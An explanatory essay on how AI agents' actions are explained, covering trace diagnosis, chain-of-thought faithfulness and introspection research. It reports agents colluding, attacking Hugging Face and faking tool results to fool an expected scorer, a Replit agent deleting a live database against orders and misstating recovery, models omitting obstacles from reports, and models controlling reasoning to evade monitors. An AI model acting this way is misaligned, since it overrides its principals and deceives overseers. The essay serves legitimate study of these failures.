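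The agent's written reasoning is the part of the record that looks most like an answer to "why". Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, consider such reasoning necessary but insufficient, because a model's report of its reasons can differ from what drove its behaviour. They recommend linking each stated intention to the tool call and result that followed, and pointing out where the two disagree. They also propose a "minimal explanation packet", which contains the explanation, the evidence for it and the results of any checks. For the cancellation, the packet would hold the sentence in which the agent blamed the note, the log lines where the note appears, and the result of the rerun without it.

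### Finding the step that went wrong

People who read the trace of a failed run usually want to know which step went wrong and why the model took it. In the airline's case, the log is enough to identify the step, because it shows that the agent cancelled the booking before looking up the price of a Monday ticket. But a developer who stopped there might add "check prices before cancelling" to the instructions and leave the faulty memory system unfixed.

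In a long run, or one with several agents, even the step that caused a failure is hard to find. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tests whether LLMs can find it in failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The paper defines this decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. The LLMs tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

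The definition accounts for some of the difficulty. A log shows what followed the mistake, but the reader has to imagine what would have followed if the agent had avoided it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from TRAIL, a 2025 collection of human-annotated traces on which leading LLMs were also unreliable at diagnosing failures.

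### Attribution and trace diagnosis compared

Chaduvula and colleagues set out to compare feature attribution, which scores inputs, with diagnosis from traces. They report that attribution works well on a static task but cannot reliably diagnose agents' failures. This conclusion needs some care because the two halves of the study measured different things.

In the static half of the study, simple classifiers sorted job advertisements into IT jobs and others, and attribution methods ranked the words by influence. The researchers then altered the input slightly and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for the best classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network. These figures measure only how stable the rankings are, so a method that always gave the same wrong ranking would score 1.

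The agent half of the study used traces from two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline simulates airline customer service, with tools for searching, rebooking and cancelling, and AssistantBench sets tasks that require browsing the web. The researchers had GPT-5, an LLM from OpenAI, check each trace for violations of six rules, without giving it information on whether the run had succeeded. The rules included choosing suitable tools, recovering from errors and keeping track of the current state. An airline agent breaks the state-tracking rule if, for example, it tries to change the date of a booking it has already cancelled.

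On TAU-bench Airline, the judge found that the agent had lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The paper's abstract describes this as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which suggests that the fault causes failure, but the paper acknowledges that its evidence is mainly correlational. A hard task may both make the agent lose track of the state and cause it to fail for other reasons.

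The sample was also small, with only 50 airline runs. The percentages are consistent with 10 faults in 19 failures and 6 in 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. A difference of this size would be fairly unusual by chance in a single comparison, but the study made twelve, one for each rule on each benchmark. On AssistantBench, losing track of the state was no more common in failures than in successes, but only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded, which left almost nothing to compare the failures with.

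Some faults that look serious in a trace may not matter much. On TAU-bench Airline, the judge found incorrect tool calls in 45% of successful runs and 32% of failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that many of these were minor errors that the agent could recover from. An engineer who looked only at failed runs might blame the incorrect tool calls in them.

The researchers applied attribution to the airline runs, but they used it to explain a separate model rather than the agent's own choices. They trained this model on the judge's marks to predict whether a run would succeed, then measured which marks most influenced its predictions. Failing to act in line with the user's goals ranked first, and losing track of the state ranked second. The researchers did not test whether attribution could show which sentence of a prompt led the agent to a particular tool call. Their results do support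 the narrower claim that a developer can learn more about one failed run from a fault named in its trace than from a ranking of faults across all runs.

### Turning a trace into an explanation

The trace of an agent's run can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and few people would read one. Vineis and colleagues found that LLM-written summaries of traces are often wrong.

Their alternative builds a structured report before writing any prose. The program splits the user's goal into requirements that can be checked separately. At each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled and whether the trace contains evidence for it, either in the agent's own text or in the tool outputs. An LLM proposes these entries with pointers to the trace, and ordinary code discards any entry whose pointer does not lead to a suitable item. A second prompt then turns the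 finished report into prose.

Suppose one requirement in the airline's case is that a new Monday ticket must cost less than the change fee. The agent cancelled as though this had been established, but nothing in the trace supported it, so the report would label the step "ungrounded". That warning is useful, and the engineer could verify it in a minute. But the label would be the same whether the agent cancelled because of the note, the fee or a random draw.

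The program processed 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools such as web search. For 32 of these traces, a person built the same kind of report by hand. The program's reports scored an average of 0.816 out of 1 for agreement with the human ones. When an LLM filled in the same form in one go, its reports averaged 0.061, and 74% of them scored zero. One wrong detail made a whole entry count as an error, so 0.061 does not mean that 94% of what the LLM wrote was false.

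The comparison of the prose explanations is easier to interpret. Human judges rated 46% of the narratives an LLM wrote directly from the trace as unfaithful to it, although they rated 73% as reasonably complete. They rated none of the narratives from the full program as unfaithful. All the narratives came from the same inexpensive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes when summarising the trace directly.

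On one set of 23 direct summaries, people rated the overall quality of 22% positively, while an LLM judge rated 83% positively. The judge was better at spotting unfaithful narratives when it could compare them with the structured report, and it then found 14 of the 16 that people had rejected. Companies that plan to check their agents' explanations automatically should therefore give the checker a more reliable source than the narrative itself.

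In this study, a narrative counts as "faithful" if it matches the trace, whether or not it matches the process behind the behaviour. If the airline's agent wrote that it was cancelling because of the fee, a narrative that repeated this would be faithful to the trace but still give the passenger the wrong reason. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can explain only the behaviour and evidence in the record.

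### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

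METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain what the agents were doing. METR is an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators had far better records than most investigators do. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for 7 to 13 July.

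The investigators had to reconstruct the times of single actions because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. They tested their method on 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. One apparent act of tampering seemed to have happened before the message board existed. METR thinks that probably the transcript was out of order, the reconstructed time was wrong, or the action was not tampering.

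### Why the agents joined the attack

Stealing the answers to the benchmark would be an obvious motive. METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The evidence is largely what the agents wrote in their reasoning. An LLM read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and marked every reason it found:

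| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
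| To help other agents | 21 |

The counts for the two leading reasons are close, but when the LLM had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60% and solutions or other agents' records to about 30%. METR says that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer, and that it had no time to inspect the classifications carefully. The table is good evidence that most of the agents wrote about the scorer, but weaker evidence that the scorer mattered more to them than solutions did.

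Other facts support METR's conclusion. Within hours of the first message on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. According to METR, they could have submitted it and passed. They did not because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Someone who knew only the agents' actions and the real scoring rule would have seen them spend days on work they did not need to do to pass. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this observer could have attributed almost any goal to the agents by assuming that they planned badly.

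The agents' mistaken belief makes their behaviour much easier to understand, and the evidence for it includes their actions as well as their private reasoning. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, in case the scorer later penalised them for it. Some also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the others learn how the scorer worked. These actions are hard to explain unless the belief was guiding them.

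The transcripts also show that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Such objections occasionally changed what an agent did. When one agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first accepted the veto. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited the agents' actions, so a reader who expected agents to act on their written objections would usually have been wrong.

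Experiments are needed to determine how far this written reasoning reflects what drove the models. METR's records can show that a reason appeared before an action and that many agents with the same reason acted alike, but not that an agent without that reason would not have taken that action.

### When the agent can alter the record

An ordinary log is useful partly because the agent has no control over it. In this incident, the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, which gave them a motive to falsify them. At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool results that the agents deliberately faked. In one, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause because a different command had run.

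The faked results METR found were all small tests and easy to notice. The technique required preparations that remained visible in the transcript, and it could not erase earlier entries. METR looked for more ambitious falsification and found none, but admits that the most successful kind might leave no sign in a transcript. METR had similar doubts about the message board, because some agents had gained enough access by 19 July to make editing or deleting messages feasible, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. It considers this unlikely to have changed the record in any important way.

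The airline's tool calls are more trustworthy, provided a separate system logs them. If the trace and the booking database both show a cancellation at the same moment, the engineer can be confident that the booking was cancelled. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could check messages in a similar way, because the board and the transcripts were separate records, but they could not check every command this way.

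### Who read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them in six days. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest had run on an unreleased research model.

METR reports several errors by its AI assistants. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, an attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and given it a harmless-sounding description, but one assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second assistant to review the case, it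 replied that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they had to rely a good deal on the assistants. They say they are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident. They noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol misleading them on purpose, but they could not rule it out. Vineis and colleagues measured this weakness of relying on LLMs on a small scale, where an LLM judge overrated explanations that people found poor.

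### How independent the accounts are

Several reports on the incident appeared in late August 2026, but they are not all independent. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same document as METR's. OpenAI's own technical report drew partly on the joint investigation. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, notes in a summary with the same title that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their remit. The two reports may agree on a point only because OpenAI took it from the investigators, or because both relied on the same OpenAI records.

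Some important facts rest on OpenAI's word, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that METR was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. The accounts also cover different periods. METR's analysis stops on 13 July and draws almost entirely on the week before. In a conference presentation, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. METR's report mentions both points, but the investigators did not examine them because they were outside the agreed scope.

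OpenAI also limited the investigators to publishing thirty direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning, so many passages in the report are paraphrases. METR states that, except where the report says so, nothing else important to its conclusions was removed by OpenAI. METR also admits that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms, and called for the kind of access that official investigators have after a transport accident. Such access would let other people check the paraphrases, but it would not make the agents' motives any easier to determine.

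### The Replit database deletion

There was less doubt about what happened in a smaller incident a year earlier, but the explanation came almost entirely from the agent. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which makes programming tools. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

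Lemkin published screenshots of the conversation, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, so the instruction and the deletion are well established. It is also well established that an agent working on the development of the application could reach the live data. Masad announced that Replit would separate development from the live data. The agent's access explains how the deletion was possible, much as the missing confirmation step answers the regulator's question to the airline, but it does not show the model's reasons.

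When Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results from the database. A log would show what the database had returned, but no log entry corresponds to panic, and a model trained on human text could produce that explanation whatever had led to the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He disproved this by restoring it, but nobody had a similar way to test whether the agent had panicked.

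The Hugging Face investigators could read reasoning that the agents wrote before and during the attack, in hundreds of runs, and messages that led other agents to act. In the Replit case, the best-known explanation was one agent's answer to a question asked afterwards. An agent answering such a question usually has the same text as the person asking, and no stored record of the computation that chose the command.

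### What the records rule out

Records can rule out some explanations of why an agent acted. The Hugging Face agents had the correct flags two days before the attack, so they did not attack to get them. Their instructions allowed only the specified flaw, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain the cheating. In the airline's case, the log shows that the agent had not looked up Monday's fare before it cancelled, so it cannot have compared the two prices and misjudged them. These conclusions depend on the order of events, the information in front of the agent or the actions it took, which a good trace records directly.

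Causes that nobody recorded are harder to rule out. About 1,200 agents helped one another without instructions, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. This training might explain much of the incident, but it was outside METR's remit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the further work METR wants, such as finding out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR also could not explain some simpler events, such as a large fraction of the agents stopping at the same moment early on 12 July.

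The most direct test of METR's explanation would be to put the same agents in the same situation and tell them that the scorer would not read their transcripts. If they then submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, there would be much stronger evidence that the mistaken belief caused their behaviour. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.

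## Experiments on models' written reasoning and self-reports

METR could read the Hugging Face agents' written reasoning, but it had no independent knowledge of their motives to compare it with. Experimenters can plant a known cause, such as a hint in the prompt, and check whether the model's account mentions it. They have tested both the chain of thought and the explanations models give when asked afterwards.

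### Notes on a whiteboard

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, imagine a person in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person loses all memory of having been there. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word, until they have written the solution.

The person would have to write down intermediate results, because they would forget everything else. They might do several steps in their head and write only the last one, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. A visitor who read the finished board could easily misunderstand how the person solved the problem, even though the person could not have solved it without the board.

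An LLM is in a similar position. If S_k is the text so far and M(S_k) is the token that the model M produces from it, the next text is

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where ⊕ means joining the two. The network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and the text is all that carries results from one token to the next. Software usually saves some of the network's internal values to avoid computing them again, but they would come out the same. The written reasoning can therefore be a cause of the answer, and changing it may change everything that follows. But it only has to contain what the model needs in order to continue, which may not include how the model got that far.

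Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs the earlier numbers, but a reader who sees only the list cannot tell how the program got from 14 to 42. Another program might have multiplied 14 by 3, using a formula that multiplies each number by a factor that depends on its position. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well.

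The third program shows that a model's written reasoning could encode something other than what a reader takes it to say. It does not show that models usually work this way. Levy and colleagues go too far when they state that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, because their argument shows only that the tokens need not be one.

In the airline's case, suppose the old note leads the agent to write "The change fee is high, so I will cancel and rebook", which leads it to call the cancellation function. Deleting that sentence would prevent the cancellation, so the sentence is one of the causes. But it gives the passenger the wrong reason, because the cancellation depended on the note rather than the fee.

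### The hint test

Researchers measure how often a chain of thought leaves out a cause as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records the answer.
2. The researcher adds a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and asks the question again.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
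4. A person or another LLM reads the new reasoning in those cases and judges whether it mentions the hint.

Suppose the hint changes 300 answers out of 1,000, and the reasoning mentions it in 75 of those cases. The score is 25%. The other 700 questions don't count, because reasoning that doesn't mention a hint leaves out nothing important if the hint had no effect. Since models choose tokens partly at random, a few of the 300 answers might have changed even without the hint. A careful study either estimates how many and subtracts them, or removes the randomness.

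Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) made the test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then often chose (A) for the new question and wrote an argument for it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations of answers that followed a planted bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

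Those models had little or no special training in written reasoning. In April 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results for two models that had been trained for it. According to Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and did not mention the hints.

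Both models are now old, and the percentages depend on the choice of hints, so they are poor estimates of how often a current agent's reasoning omits something. The results still show that reasoning can look complete when it isn't. Inventing a false reason is worse than leaving out a true one. If the airline's agent had cancelled without giving a reason, the engineer would have known to look for one, but the sentence about the fee might stop her from looking.

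### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave something out. Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the hint test on three fairly small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the relevant cases. They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed.

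One of these tests replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it. In many settings, over 20% of the failed explanations passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. Another test trains the model to forget one reasoning step, then has it answer the question again without writing anything first. For one model, at least half of the explanations that the researchers could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

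These results show that the written reasoning often affected the outcome, but not that it was accurate. For example, replacing the airline agent's sentence about the fee with dots would save the booking, which would show only that the sentence had an effect.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question x and reasoning c. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning that the model writes after reading x_h. Then

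direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

A hint's direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability from adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning. Its indirect effect is the change from removing the hint but keeping the reasoning it led to. Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%. If the probability is 30% with the hint and the old reasoning, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If it is 45% with the new reasoning and no hint, the indirect effect is 35 points.

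With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on every task, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint gave away the answer in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the answer. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer rather than just justifying a decision the model had already made. But text can pass on an influence without describing it. For example, the sentence about the fee might carry the whole effect of the old note.

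Their third argument is that models are more likely to mention the hint at least once if they get more attempts. They generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. This is weak evidence that the reasoning was faithful, because if each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A passenger would also get only one explanation. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made little difference, which Zaman and Srivastava take as evidence that the mentions are not random. However, the curve would also be nearly flat if explanations mentioned those hints at random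 but very rarely.

The LLM judge was not very good at recognising mentions of the hint. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the explanations it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the explanations that mentioned it. The false positives and missed mentions roughly cancel out, so the overall rate of mentions may be about right, but the label on any one explanation is unreliable. The researchers repeated the tests with dots and forgotten steps on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

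Zaman and Srivastava rightly claim only that failing to mention a hint does not by itself prove that reasoning is unfaithful. But the hint test selects cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Someone who asks why the model chose C instead of B needs to know about the hint, and an explanation that omits it doesn't answer their question, even if the rest is accurate.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

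By analogy with a person working at a whiteboard, a chain of thought should be most likely to contain the important reasoning when a problem takes a long time to solve. The person can write only the answer to a problem they solve in ten seconds, but must write down most of the important results for one that takes an hour.

METR tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making the hints harder, so that a model had to work through several steps to get an answer from one. When a model could not do these steps without writing them out, it almost always showed in its reasoning that it was using the hint. The hints in earlier studies were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything about them.

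The old note in the airline's prompt, "customer wants to cancel", is like a simple hint. It can influence the agent without any calculation, so the engineer should not expect the agent's written reasoning to mention it. If the agent had compared six fares under three sets of rules, its reasoning would probably show most of the comparison. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how an agent carried out a long calculation than of what made it lean towards cancelling.

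Readers may not recognise the important steps in a model's reasoning even when the text contains them. Levy and colleagues cite a study in which people failed to identify which parts of a chain of thought had influenced which others. Researchers can investigate these influences by resampling single steps.

### Can a model control its reasoning?

Written reasoning would be less useful as evidence if models could easily adapt it to please a reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that measures this ability. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

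OpenAI tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper on these tests, gives the example of reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed instructions like this only 5% of the time. The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. They were better at following instructions about their final answers.

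Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer or had more reinforcement learning. One open model's score fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI acknowledged that it does not know why control was so low or whether it will stay low, and that these tasks are only a substitute for testing deliberate concealment. It described the test as an early warning and promised to report future models' scores.

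A low score removes only one reason to distrust a model's written reasoning. The models in the hint test wrote misleading reasoning, and there is no evidence that they needed deliberate control to do so. A model can give a false reason simply because false reasons of that kind are common in its training text.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

Scores rose sharply within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, reports that Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of its chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking had managed only 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control.

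In one of the card's examples, Astra had to alternate capital and small letters while it solved a physics problem. It did so, but the calculation was still readable. In another, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. Recalling a fact takes no written steps, so the text could be about something else. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, though apparently not by using unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task requires.

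Astra's chains of thought are also shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol at the same setting, and more of them are empty or nearly so. OpenAI attributes most of the loss of information to this, since the difference between the models largely disappears in several tests when their reasoning is equally long. The difference remains in two tests, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. In one of these, which used health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the added material more often than Sol's did, so they might have revealed more about what had influenced them than Astra's reasoning did.

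OpenAI is still investigating why control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning itself, and it notes that control rose along with Astra's ability to do tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that British government tests suggest the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a more informal test using chains of simple sums. Without written reasoning, Astra succeeded half the time on chains about four times as long as those on which GPT-5.6 Sol did.

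Part of the concern is Astra's design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* (Kahn, 2026) explains that OpenAI used a technique called recurrent depth in part of the network. A block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything, which is like giving a person more time to think between words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that design changes do not account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

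Outsiders could judge such claims better if companies published a measure of how much reasoning a model can do between written tokens. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes one. This measure would also show how far METR's 2025 result still applies, because a newer model may not need to write out its reasoning on a task where an older model did.

OpenAI has since reported problems with how Astra's successors describe their work to users. It did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told journalists that one of the model's shortcomings was how it communicated the work it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra, but that model and its sibling were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according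 to an OpenAI finding quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An engineer can at least catch such omissions by comparing the report with the log.

Models also sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Exame reports that in a November 2026 study of six models by OpenAI, this suspicion appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one particular test, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. These figures count only written suspicions, so they don't show whether a suspicion affected what the model did, or how often a model had information that it was in a test but didn't mention it.

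OpenAI concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described testing models during training and before deployment for "monitorability", meaning how reliably someone can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model can be monitorable without explaining itself faithfully. For example, if the airline's agent wrote "I will cancel without asking her", a supervisor could stop it in time, even if the rest of its reasoning gave the wrong motive.

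### Asking the agent afterwards

Unlike a chain of thought, which comes before an action and can influence it, an answer to "why did you do that?" comes too late to have affected the action. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" was such an answer, as is any explanation the airline's agent gives the passenger after her booking is gone.

An accurate answer is possible in principle. When the model replies, it processes the earlier text again or uses values saved from the first time. If the same model reads exactly the same text, its internal values from just before the cancellation are available while it writes its explanation. But it may not use them, and may instead write what people usually say in such situations. If the scaffold has deleted the earlier reasoning, or another model answers the passenger, some or all of those values are gone.

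An accurate answer does not prove that the model used this information either. A model that reads the note "customer wants to cancel" in its prompt can guess that the note mattered, and so can anyone else who reads the log. Researchers who study introspection therefore look for facts about a model that nobody could infer from the text.

### Noticing an implanted concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created such facts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's internal activity as it processed a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activity for other words, and used the difference as a pattern for the concept. He then added the pattern to the network's activity while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about, with nothing in the conversation to reveal the answer.

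The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective injection strength and layer of the network. It reported no injected concept in 100 trials without one. This is good evidence that the model's reports sometimes depend on its internal state, but they would not work well as an alarm. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If 10 in 1,000 conversations contained an injected concept, the model would catch about two of them and, at a 3% false-alarm rate, could raise about 30 false alarms.

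Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent why it acted. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also implanted the matching concept in the network's activity before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier internal state, which an outside reader could not have done. But the reason it gave was still false, because Lindsey had put the word there.

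Follow-up studies in 2026 found that the results depend heavily on the question. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested an open model with 32 billion weights, which at first denied nearly every implant. When they gave it an accurate account of how a model might introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to about 39%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald found that models could often detect that something was unusual but not identify it, and then tended to guess common words such as "apple".

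An agent with this ability might correctly report that something had affected it but name the wrong cause. Detecting a concept is also easier than explaining an action. To say truthfully that it cancelled because of the note, the airline's agent would need to report how the note affected its decision, not merely that the note was represented inside the model.

### Reporting what influenced a decision

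In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can report what influences their choices. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices, for example between flats, according to randomly chosen weights. One set might give natural light a large positive weight and size a small negative one. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave to each feature and compared the answers with the weights inferred from their choices.

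The correlation between the reported and true weights was about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reports, it rose to about 0.75 for decisions that the examples did not cover. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. At 0.75, the reports account for a little over half of the variation in the true weights. This is much better than guessing, but many individual reports would still be wrong, and some might have the wrong sign. Choosing between two flats described by a few numerical features is also far simpler than making a decision based on a long prompt.

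In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe several aspects of their own computations, including what internal features represented and how particular parts of the input influenced the output. The researchers could check the descriptions by experiment, for instance by removing part of the input and running the model again. After tens of thousands of training examples, the models could describe cases they had not seen before, though far from perfectly. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable, which suggests that they had some access to their own workings that other models lacked.

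An airline could use this method to train its agent to predict which parts of a prompt changed the agent's decision. The engineer would first have to run thousands of experiments to find the right answers for training, then keep testing the trained agent on new cases. A good record on those tests would be a reason to trust the agent's reports about similar decisions.

### People also misreport their reasons

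One objection to these tests is that people don't have reliable access to their own reasons either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings on a table and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

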